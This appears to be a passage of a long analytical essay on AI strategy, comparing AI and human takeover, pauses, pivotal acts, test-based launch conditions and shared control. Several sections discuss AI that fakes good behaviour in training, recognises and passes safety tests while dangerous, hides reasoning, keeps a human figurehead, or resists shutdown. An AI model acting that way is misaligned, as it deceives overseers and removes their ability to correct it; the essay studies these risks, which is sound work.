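Davidson first compares an average AI with an average human, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also monitor AI's behaviour far more closely than any society monitors its members.

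But an AI or a person that takes over the world would not be average. If an AI does it, its training has clearly failed. Davidson argues that this is mainly evidence that the AI did not learn to accept human control. It is weaker evidence that the AI did not learn to care about good things, because an AI with kind goals might also want power to pursue them. A person who takes over the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would not have these motives. It would also be less likely to make stupid mistakes, although a human ruler who took advice from AI could avoid those too.

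Davidson himself gives some reasons for doubt. A ruler with total power and enormous wealth has less reason to mistreat people than one who is still fighting for power. Future AI may also learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, and develop drives that make it productive but not kind. One of his examples is an aversion to the clock showing that a task is late. A future devoted to satisfying that drive would be worth almost nothing.

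Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, mostly criticise Davidson's trust in training. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because developers reward good behaviour, so this behaviour is no evidence of what it will do with power. Davidson's comparison dates from January 2025, and Mills's more recent account of unreleased models that hide their reasoning is a reason to trust good behaviour less.

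Other commenters argue that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in extinction. They reason that hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, since most of what people want, from love to fearful obedience, comes from other people. One commenter replies that a ruler might find AI companions more agreeable and get rid of the humans. This commenter also suspects that an unconstrained Hitler would have killed over 95% of humanity.

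One commenter points out that a human dictatorship might at least change one day, while extinction is final. That advantage shrinks if AI can keep a regime in place for millions of years. Another commenter expects a dictator's cruelty to be mostly local, because few people have strong wishes about what happens in other galaxies. Most of the universe might then turn out fine. But someone points out in reply that a power-hungry ruler has no reason to leave the rest of the universe to other people, and might send machines to collect all its energy.

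AI takeovers and human takeovers seem to differ more in how widely their outcomes vary than in how good they are on average. Most AI takeovers would probably be worth close to 0, because the AI either kills everyone or does not care about what people value. Human rule could be much better or much worse than that. If Davidson is right that AI would keep some good values, catastrophe is less bad than in the running example. If a world under an escaped AI were worth 0.2, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would rise from 19% to about 24%.

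Some people might conclude that a human takeover is worth having as protection against AI. Suppose a human takeover destroys only a tenth of the future's value, while an AI takeover destroys all of it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup that prevents an AI takeover would then be good for humanity if the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise above 10%.

A reply in the same discussion objects that the leader of a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over. If the AI does so, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% overall but only 5% in the cases where a coup could succeed. Without the coup, the future in those cases is worth 0.95, and the coup lowers it to 0.90. The handover is weaker evidence of alignment if the AI is patient, since a misaligned system might keep a human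 figurehead until it no longer needed one.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A regime could fall far below 0 in several ways. A sadistic or vengeful ruler might want people to suffer, and a fanatical one might think they deserve it. Someone who wants concessions from compassionate people could threaten to create suffering, then carry out the threat so that later threats are believed. An indifferent regime might run billions of digital minds as workers without asking whether they suffer, much as people now breed animals for food.

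The worst cases seem improbable, because very few people value suffering for its own sake and causing it doesn't help with most other goals. MacAskill and Assadi expect far fewer future actors to try to maximise the bad than the good, though they don't expect the number to be zero. Some people also doubt that huge numbers of beings would go on living if they found life worse than not existing. But a regime that controlled their bodies or software might not give them the choice.

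Even so, a small probability can have a large effect. Suppose the gamble in the running example also has a 0.1% chance of leading to a regime worth −100, and the chance of the secure state is 0.1 percentage points lower as a result. This alone lowers the acceptable chance of catastrophe from 19% to about 9%, a larger reduction than the 10% chance of an ordinary bad lock-in causes. At 0.2%, the gamble is no longer worth taking, even with no chance of extinction.

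The −100 is invented, but numbers of that size are hard to rule out. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and find it plausible that a version ten times as large would be ten times as bad, whereas a paradise ten times as large doesn't seem ten times as good. If goodness has an upper limit near the value of one happy solar system and badness has no limit, the worst use of the 10²² star systems within reach would be more than 10²² times as bad as paradise is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome were more than one in 10²². They present this as a problem for the idea that goodness has a limit. It is also a reason to be cautious about comparing expected values, because nobody can estimate such a small probability to within a factor of a million.

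A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the gamble with waiting. If waiting also has a 0.1% chance of leading to the regime worth −100, the baseline falls by about 0.1 and the limit returns to about 19%. Because only the difference between the two probabilities matters, the developer needs to know whether its own bid would make such a regime more likely, but not how likely the regime is overall. Concentrating power in fewer hands would probably make it more likely, while keeping power away from someone crueller would make it less likely.

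### The same odds, judged by ruler and public

Bostrom points out that we must choose a standard of value before we can say how serious a risk is. An adviser to one decision maker might use that person's preferences, while someone setting priorities for a society needs an ethical standard. The people running a lasting regime and the people living under it would rate how bad it is very differently.

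Suppose the developer in the running example would become the permanent ruler if the bid ended in lock-in. It rates its own rule at 0.9, and the public rates the same regime at 0.1. They agree on every probability and on all other values, including 0.6 for waiting. The table shows how the expected values change as lock-in becomes more likely and the secure state less likely, with the chance of catastrophe held at 10%.

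| Chance of lock-in | Value of the gamble to the public | Value to the ruler | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, public | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 19% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.74 | none | 24% |

At a 10% chance of lock-in, the ruler and the public would both take the gamble. At 30%, the ruler still thinks the gamble is clearly better than waiting, but the public would be better off if nobody tried. Even a careful, well-informed ruler could make this choice, because it faces the same danger of extinction as everyone else but has little to lose from lock-in.

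The public and the ruler also disagree about delay. In the earlier example, spending a year to cut the chance of lock-in from 10% to 9% raised the value of the gamble by 1.3% for the public, enough to justify the delay at a background risk of 1% a year. For the ruler the gain is only 0.1%, so the ruler would prefer to launch now. A ruler that rated its own rule at 1.2, above the secure state, would want to spend the year making lock-in more likely.

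Fear of a rival widens the gap between the risk the public should accept and the risk the would-be ruler should accept. Suppose waiting has a 50% chance of leading to the secure state, a 30% chance of extinction, and a 20% chance of a rival's permanent rule. The public values the rival's regime at 0.1, the same as the would-be ruler's, because it would be ruled by someone else either way. The would-be ruler hates the rival and values its regime at −0.5. If all other values stay the same, waiting is worth 0.52 to the public and 0.40 to the ruler. If the chance of lock-in is again 10%, the public should accept up to a 27% chance of catastrophe, and the ruler up to 47%. The rival can make the same calculation with the roles reversed.

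Treating "the public" as one group is a simplification too. People whom the regime favours may rate it almost as highly as the ruler does. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that even people who want the best long-run future may disagree about what to count. Some count only human pleasure and pain, while others include animals or things other than pleasure. If a regime was pleasant for humans but depended on the suffering of digital minds, its citizens might rate it 0.8, while anyone who counted those minds might rate it far below 0.

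A regime that can shape its citizens' values can make them approve of it, so asking them later wouldn't settle the question. Unanimous approval in advance isn't proof either. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a future that looked best but was dismally flawed.

Would-be rulers have more in common with the public while none of them knows who will win. Davidson and colleagues argue that in this position, which philosophers call a veil of ignorance, strong safeguards against coups are in the interest of even the most powerful people. If being the permanent ruler is worth 0.9 and living under someone else is worth 0.1, a leader with a 10% chance of winning should rate lasting personal rule at 0.18, close to the public's figure. At an 80% chance, the leader's figure is 0.74, so leaders are more likely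 to accept limits on their power before any of them is far ahead.

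## Do waiting and pausing have failed exits and bad lock-in of their own?

The running example gives waiting a value of 0.6 without describing what happens during the wait. Waiting requires somebody to hold back, and usually to persuade or force others to hold back too, and both can go wrong.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the strongest recent case that caution is risky too. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will follow within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future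 generations, who dominate much of his earlier work, for another time.

### Long lives and bad regimes

Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance afterwards. Someone with a constant chance m of dying each year can expect to live 1/m more years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is more than q₀/m₀, or

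x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes that people can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, they could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever and live about 1,400 years on average. If life is as good as before, developing superintelligence would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them is below about 97%.

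The same rule can represent a bad regime as a lower quality of life, a shorter life, or both. The table applies the rule to several cases. The last column discounts future years by 3% a year, as Bostrom does in many of his later models.

| Life after a launch that kills nobody | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, twice as good as now | 99% | 72% |
| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97% | 44% |
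| 1,400 years, half as good | 94% | none |
| 1,400 years, a tenth as good | 71% | none |
| 60 years, as good as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, half as good | none | none |

Without discounting, a regime that halves the quality of everyone's life lowers the limit only from 97% to 94%. The rule adds up years, and 1,400 years at half quality count as 700 full years, far more than the 40 that people have now. Launching would stop being worthwhile only if the regime made a year worth less than a thirty-fifth of a year today. But if the regime also withholds longevity, so that people can expect 60 years, they get the equivalent of only 30 full years, and launching isn't worthwhile even at no risk.

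Most of this depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 40 years count as 18, and 1,400 years count as 33. Halving the quality of life is then enough to rule out the launch. Anyone who quotes the 97% should therefore state the discount rate it assumes.

The rule also assumes that life after the launch is better than death. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader objects that the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another replies that servants have no economic use once machines do everything better, but the first reader thinks the powerful may want dominance more than labour. If a tenth of the launches that kill nobody led to such a regime, and each year under it were as bad as a present year is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 96% without discounting and from 44% to 30%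 with discounting.

An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. A commenter suggests that perhaps only the world's 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 78,000. If a tenth of humanity got the long lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 77%, although the other nine tenths would face that risk without getting any extra years.

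### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets safety improve while people wait. If the risk shrinks at a steady rate k, people now alive should launch once it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Binder's formula is almost the same, but it gave a threshold of 1% because it used a 0.1% risk of extinction where Bostrom's uses ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year. So most of Bostrom's impatience comes from counting deaths that would not end humanity.

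The next table gives some of his results without discounting.

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years | Wait 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 16 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |

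When safety research moves fast, the wait is short because researchers finish most of the work quickly. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk very little while people go on dying. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With safety progress of 10% a year, somebody who expects to live another eight years should favor launching at a risk above 50%, while somebody with 60 years left should favor waiting until it is below 15%. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay.

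Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

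It also removes most of the advantage that long lives give a launch that ends in a bad regime. Humanity can have a very long future whether or not anyone launches now, so launching no longer counts as adding 35 times as many years. If waiting is worth 0.6, it is better than a permanent regime that halves the value of the future, however safe the launch. Bostrom himself notes that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

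### Why he prefers a short, late pause

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching as soon as the technology works, because he expects safety research to be especially productive just after developers have a system ready to launch. Researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and eventually to 2%.

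On these assumptions, a pause of 1.3 years cuts a 20% risk to about 10%, but five more years at the slower rate would cut it only to 8%. For initial risks of 20–50%, the best pause is usually between a few months and a little over a year. Bostrom concludes that if developers could also choose how quickly to reach this stage, they should often hurry there and then pause.

He assumes the fast burst of progress rather than measuring it. Hurrying to the stopping point may also make it harder to stop there, since rivals will have hurried too. He mentions that the world could become more dangerous around this time, for instance through new bioweapons or a war over AI, and that this would favour a shorter pause.

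Gan gives a more general test of whether to postpone a pause. The value of a short pause is roughly the share of danger its research removes, times the danger still ahead, minus the danger the pause adds. Later research may be more productive, but by then some of the danger has passed and pausing is riskier. Suppose research during an early month-long pause removes 4% of a remaining 50% danger, while the pause adds 0.1 percentage points. The pause reduces the danger by 1.9 points. If research during a later month-long pause removes 10% of a remaining 30% danger, but the pause adds 1.5 points, the reduction is only 1.5 points. The early pause is better even though the later research is two and a half times as productive.

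### How a pause goes wrong

These calculations assume that someone can set the launch date at will. Bostrom says that nobody can, and he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most of them match an outcome of the gamble.

Attempts to pause AI can fail in many ways. Governments may ignore calls for a pause, and if no catastrophe follows, people will be less willing to listen next time. A pause that comes too early can have the same effect. Lawmakers may pass rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. Countries may sign an agreement and then cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until the quarrel becomes a conflict. The campaign for a pause may also convince governments that AI is too important to lose, turn some activists violent, or lead AI companies to unite against it and push safety researchers aside.

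A failed pivotal act has some of the same effects, since it also shows rivals what is at stake. But a failed campaign for a pause doesn't involve attacking anyone's computers, so it gives other countries less reason to retaliate. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might help, because governments may fund more safety research as an easier alternative to a pause. Such a campaign could therefore leave the world slightly above or slightly below the baseline.

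In a partial exit, the pause holds only in some places. Development may go underground or move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. If the law exempts national security, the work may move to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it and a small group may more easily use it in a coup. The pause also prolongs the danger from existing AI and from anything else that a more advanced system could have helped prevent. If the pause causes a recession, people may come to see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

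Another partial exit from a pause resembles a temporary monopoly that ends badly. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody trains new systems. If these improvements cut the cost of training to a quarter each year, developers could train a system 64 times as large for the same money after a three-year pause. Capabilities might then jump, and society would have had no practice with the weaker systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until anyone can build a dangerous AI on a home computer and no government can prevent this.

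A pause that works can still lead to bad lock-in. Enforcing it may require surveillance and control that could push the world towards totalitarianism. Governments may also announce a short moratorium and never lift it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but, at the edge, always decides to wait another minute. Even without such procrastination, the delay might last forever if each generation of decision-makers is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competition would normally end such a delay, but a single dominant developer or a world authority would have no competitors.

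How bad a permanent ban would be depends on what one values, as with any comfortable plateau. For people alive today, it would mean dying at the usual age.

A ban on advanced AI is harder to make permanent than a regime run by advanced AI, because a government that really forbids the technology still has ageing leaders and needs people to obey it. If the ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. This protection against lock-in disappears if the government secretly keeps the AI it forbids to everyone else.

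### Three kinds of pause

The risks of a pause depend largely on who imposes it. Bostrom compares a slowdown by a leading developer acting alone, a moratorium imposed by one government, and an international prohibition. The table sorts their main weaknesses by outcome.

| Who pauses | How it fails | How it only partly works | How it could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | Its lead is too short to use | Rivals catch up and the pause ends | Unlikely, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself |
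| One government | It can't write workable safety rules | Work moves abroad or to the military | The ban outlasts its purpose, or leaders use exempted AI to seize power |
| Many governments | Members cheat or fall out | Work continues in secret or in countries that refuse to join | No country is left where development can resume, and the enforcers gain lasting power |

A leader that spends its own lead on safety is the least likely to cause a bad lock-in, but it also gets the least time. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that starts six months behind takes about 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone. That limit barely changes if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the follower's 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Still, a leader that needs five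 years of safety research clearly can't get that much time on its own.

A single government can pause for longer, but it can also pause for too long. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a mass movement that treats superintelligence as shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Allowing only systems that meet safety standards might be better in theory, but governments would struggle to define the standards precisely.

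An international ban has a more awkward trade-off, because loose enforcement lets the least cooperative countries carry on, while tight enforcement leaves no outside competitor to end the ban if it is a mistake. But a ban without military exemptions could avoid the danger that one government keeps the technology for itself. Bostrom also suggests a more modest step if the US and China are about level in the race, which is to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This would give both countries more time than either could get alone, with less risk of a permanent ban, though both could still resume the race afterwards.

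### The critics

In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Kulveit objects that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that caring about children favours waiting but caring about elderly parents favours hurrying, and that AI could make the world easier to understand. He concedes that people's desire for the world not to end needs a separate analysis.

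Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, goes further and argues that if only the living counted, every past generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom doesn't endorse counting only the living as the whole of morality, but he thinks it may deserve some weight. He adds that voters and governments do little for people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction.

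Habryka is right about this, and the difference affects the model's result. The commenter's 11-year delay requires only that people would give up about 110 of their 1,120 expected years for future people, not that they value all future people equally.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a developer that launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Haggstrom wants the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom partly answers this objection in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This is a reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't give any developer the right to act on it.

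Haggstrom also fears that Bostrom can disown his conclusions as mere calculations while policymakers treat them as advice. Kulveit expects people to quote the paper in the same careless way, which Bostrom calls "plausible". The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Another commenter points out that, under the simple rule, a 97% risk of killing everyone counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a technology advance.

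Superintelligence may not be the only route to a long life. DaystarEld complains that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. Such a breakthrough could greatly change when people want to launch. In Bostrom's own example, people who were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years might prefer to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

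In the simple rule, even a modest chance that people now alive will reach 1,400 years without superintelligence lowers the limit substantially. A 10% chance lowers it from 97% to 87%, and a 30% chance lowers it to 68%. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify more delay, but notes that it has been slow. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason for any pause to come late.

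### The case for a ban

Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses could help humanity through the transition. Such a treaty could become a permanent ban, even though they don't seem to intend one.

Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about the size of the risk. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. At a 99% risk, the optimal wait in Bostrom's undiscounted model is 36 years if safety improves by 1% a year, 58 years if it improves by 0.1%, and forever if it doesn't improve. Someone who accepts their estimate can therefore reject an early launch even if they don't care about future generations.

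Supporters of a ban can also argue that humanity would become less helpless while it waits. Habryka expects that without advanced AI, people would quickly develop much safer technologies that made them better at governing themselves. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper thinks AI without full autonomy or generality could provide many of the same benefits and help people make wiser decisions later. A third doubts that small groups of sensible people could keep civilisation out of trouble for many decades. This disagreement matters a lot because a ban, like a temporary monopoly, is worth most if people use the time well.

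Several of the failures on Bostrom's list are reasons to design a pause carefully, not reasons to reject one. Inspections make cheating harder, and limits on chips and research reduce the sudden jump when the pause ends. But as algorithms improve, dangerous AI needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Those enforcing a long ban may then have to choose between letting some projects escape it and monitoring ordinary people closely.

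### A fair comparison

Suppose a developer considers backing an international pause instead of launching. It thinks the pause has a 50% chance of holding long enough to lead to a future worth 0.8, since the eventual launch will still carry some risk. It also sees a 40% chance that the pause fails or just moves the work elsewhere, which it values at 0.5, and a 10% chance of a bad lock-in, which it values at 0.1. The expected value of backing the pause is 0.61.

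The gamble in the running example is worth 0.69, so it looks better than the pause. If the developer had considered only pauses that hold, it would have valued the pause at 0.8 and rejected the gamble. The opposite mistake is to compare a bungled pause with a pivotal act that always works. The gamble would be worth 0.9 if the developer counted only its 10% chance of catastrophe. The developer has to consider all five outcomes for both options, using probabilities that describe what would happen if people tried each one, not what would happen if they succeeded.

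Launching and a ban also have to be judged by the same standard of value. A developer can't justify launching by the deaths it would prevent among people now alive, and then condemn a ban for the loss of trillions of future lives. If it counts future generations, it also has to count them when it estimates the harm that a launch could do by causing extinction or by putting the developer in power.

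A developer that stops every rival shares some of the dangers of a pause, because it has imposed one on everyone else. It also needs inspectors, faces a jump in capabilities if its control breaks down, and may never find the right time to give up that control. Its enforcers would have the powerful AI that a real ban would deny to its own enforcers, so its regime would probably be harder to evade than a treaty, and harder to end.

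The comparison should also include later choices. If a pause collapses, a developer that backed it can reconsider the gamble, though perhaps with a smaller lead and more suspicious rivals, whereas no one can try a pause after a launch that causes extinction.

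## Can the gamble be arranged so that mistakes can be undone?

Nothing can undo extinction, so protection against it has to work before the launch. The other bad outcomes leave people alive, and some of them may be able to correct what went wrong. A careful developer can therefore try to make catastrophe less likely by setting strict conditions for the launch, and try to make a bad regime easier to end by limiting what the winners can do. Both require giving up something, usually speed or security.

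### Launching only on evidence

Under a launch condition, a developer deploys its system only if tests show that it is safe enough. This mainly makes catastrophe less likely, although tests for hidden loyalties could also prevent some bad lock-ins.

Most of Bostrom's timing models fix the launch date in advance, but in one version the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and has to learn from tests. At the start, the chance that a launch causes catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk, and the developer runs a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. After each result, the developer reweights the seven possibilities by how likely each one made that result.

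The table shows what the developer should believe about the average risk after one test and after three.

| Safety work completed | Without tests | All tests passed | All tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for one test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Enough for three tests | 26% | 9% | 47% |

In the running example, the developer should accept at most a 19% chance of catastrophe. It could launch after three passed tests, but not after three failed ones or after the same safety work without testing. A policy that depends on test results therefore does better than any fixed launch date. Bostrom finds that this policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two, but to a longer wait if the system started out very dangerous. The calculated benefit of testing is small, partly because he assumes rare and crude tests. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes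 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them.

Waiting for results also takes time. If safety work goes as fast as in Bostrom's other scenarios, the first test comes after about two months, the second after seven and the third after a year and a half. Later tests are years apart, and a rival may not wait for them.

A worse problem is that the model assumes dangerous systems don't hide their behaviour during tests. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe system always passes, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. After three passes, the chance that the system is dangerous is below 1%. But if a dangerous system recognises tests and passes 95% of them, three passes lower the chance only from 50% to 46%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls such testing largely circular, because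 the results are trustworthy only if the system is neither able nor inclined to deceive the testers. He adds that testers have to run a system before they know whether it is safe to run, and a very persuasive one might manipulate them.

Anthropic's recent safety case, the *Risk Report* (2026), has this weakness. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. But it concedes that the models may notice tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report mainly over this possibility.

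Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, so Anthropic may have better evidence that they didn't see. The finding still counts against the gamble, because an AI that can stop every rival project would not have limited abilities to keep it safe. Its developer would have to rely on the kinds of evidence that METR found weak.

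Tests also become less useful as AI improves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research can no longer measure further progress because models score too high on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can't rely on a warning threshold if experts disagree about whether models have crossed it.

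Finally, a condition helps only if someone obeys it. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable when rivals may not stop, but a condition that the developer can rewrite is closer to a statement of intent than a binding commitment.

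In August 2026 OpenAI did act on a test. It paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found large advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Astra still stayed on track for a wide release, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181*. More safety work may have turned "wait" into "launch", as Bostrom's policy intends, or commercial pressure may have kept the release on track, and outsiders can't easily tell which. X-Risk Daily reports that OpenAI slowed its development more generally later that month, but this followed the hack of Hugging Face. A developer whose system is built to overpower all other AI projects can't count on an accident being that mild.

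### Sharing control among states

Splitting control among several governments is meant to prevent bad lock-in, since no single leader could turn the AI into a private army. It might also make failed attempts less likely, because countries with a share in the project have less reason to sabotage it.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else, keep the project highly secure and share the benefits among themselves. Narrower AI would remain legal. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this. In effect, the member states would take the gamble jointly and enforce a moratorium instead of attacking rivals.

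A joint project also needs a voting rule. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest learning from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the shares, but the permanent agreement of the 1970s capped any one member's vote at 40%. The United States accepted the cap partly because a shared system was worth more to it than one it ran alone.

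For AI, the members could enforce the voting rule with cryptography. Suppose five states each hold part of a key, and the AI accepts a new order only if enough of them use their parts. Each state has a 20% chance of wanting to use the AI to seize power. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of approving the necessary action in time. If the states decide independently, the chances are:

| Who must agree | Enough states want to seize power | Enough states approve a necessary action |
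|---|---|---|
| One state in sole control | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three or four member states to agree is better than giving one state sole control, because the others can outvote a state that is reckless or slow. Requiring unanimity is much more dangerous, since any member can block an urgent response.

But states don't decide independently. Allies may follow the same leader, and all five may take advice from the same AI. The state that hosts the computers may also be able to seize them, which would make the key useless. Sharing control also doesn't protect countries outside the group, because five allied governments could agree to rule everyone else. If China were excluded, it would probably see such a consortium as an American monopoly.

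Sharing control also weakens security. If each of five members has a 3% chance of letting a thief steal the model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 14%. A theft would turn a complete monopoly into an incomplete one, so a developer that shares control accepts a higher risk of a partial exit in return for a lower risk of a bad lock-in.

### Limits on emergency powers

A government may argue that it needs full control of AI only until the danger has passed. An expiry date is an old safeguard against abuse of such powers. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and for centuries they generally gave up power on time, but Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself for four years, and in 1937 a parliament of his supporters renewed it. In both countries the time limit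 worked only as long as somebody outside the government could enforce it.

An expiry date is therefore only as useful as the chance that renewal will be refused. If a government gets two-year powers and has an 80% chance of renewing them each time, they last 10 years on average. If control of AI helps it raise that chance to 98%, the average rises to 100 years. The AI could enforce the limit by shutting down unless several independent bodies renew its authority. This takes the decision away from the government, but a quarrel among those bodies or a missed deadline could switch off the world's protection against other AI projects.

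Outside audit is supposed to reveal abuse early, while people can still stop it. Amodei has promised to give a team of evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious. Governments prevent banks from dismissing their supervisors, but nobody could prevent a regime that had overpowered everyone else from dismissing its auditors.

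Auditing also conflicts with security. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. This precaution is sensible if the danger comes from rivals, but a company with something to hide would do the same. Readers have to trust the auditors because they can't check their reasoning.

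The third kind of limit, which Davidson and colleagues recommend, is an AI that refuses to help with a coup, as some soldiers have. If it worked, it would cause little delay. But anyone who controls training may be able to remove the refusal or give the system a secret loyalty, and an honest system may struggle to tell a coup from a lawful emergency. The gamble adds to this difficulty because disabling other countries' AI projects by force looks a lot like seizing power illegally, so an AI with sound scruples might refuse to do it. If developers train it to make an exception, a would-be dictator will try to use the same exception.

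Letting an AI judge for itself which orders are legitimate also risks catastrophe. Such an AI will sometimes disobey, and it could mistake an attempt to correct it or switch it off for a coup. A safer, narrower rule would let the AI decline to act but forbid it to resist a shutdown.

### Leaving the large decisions open

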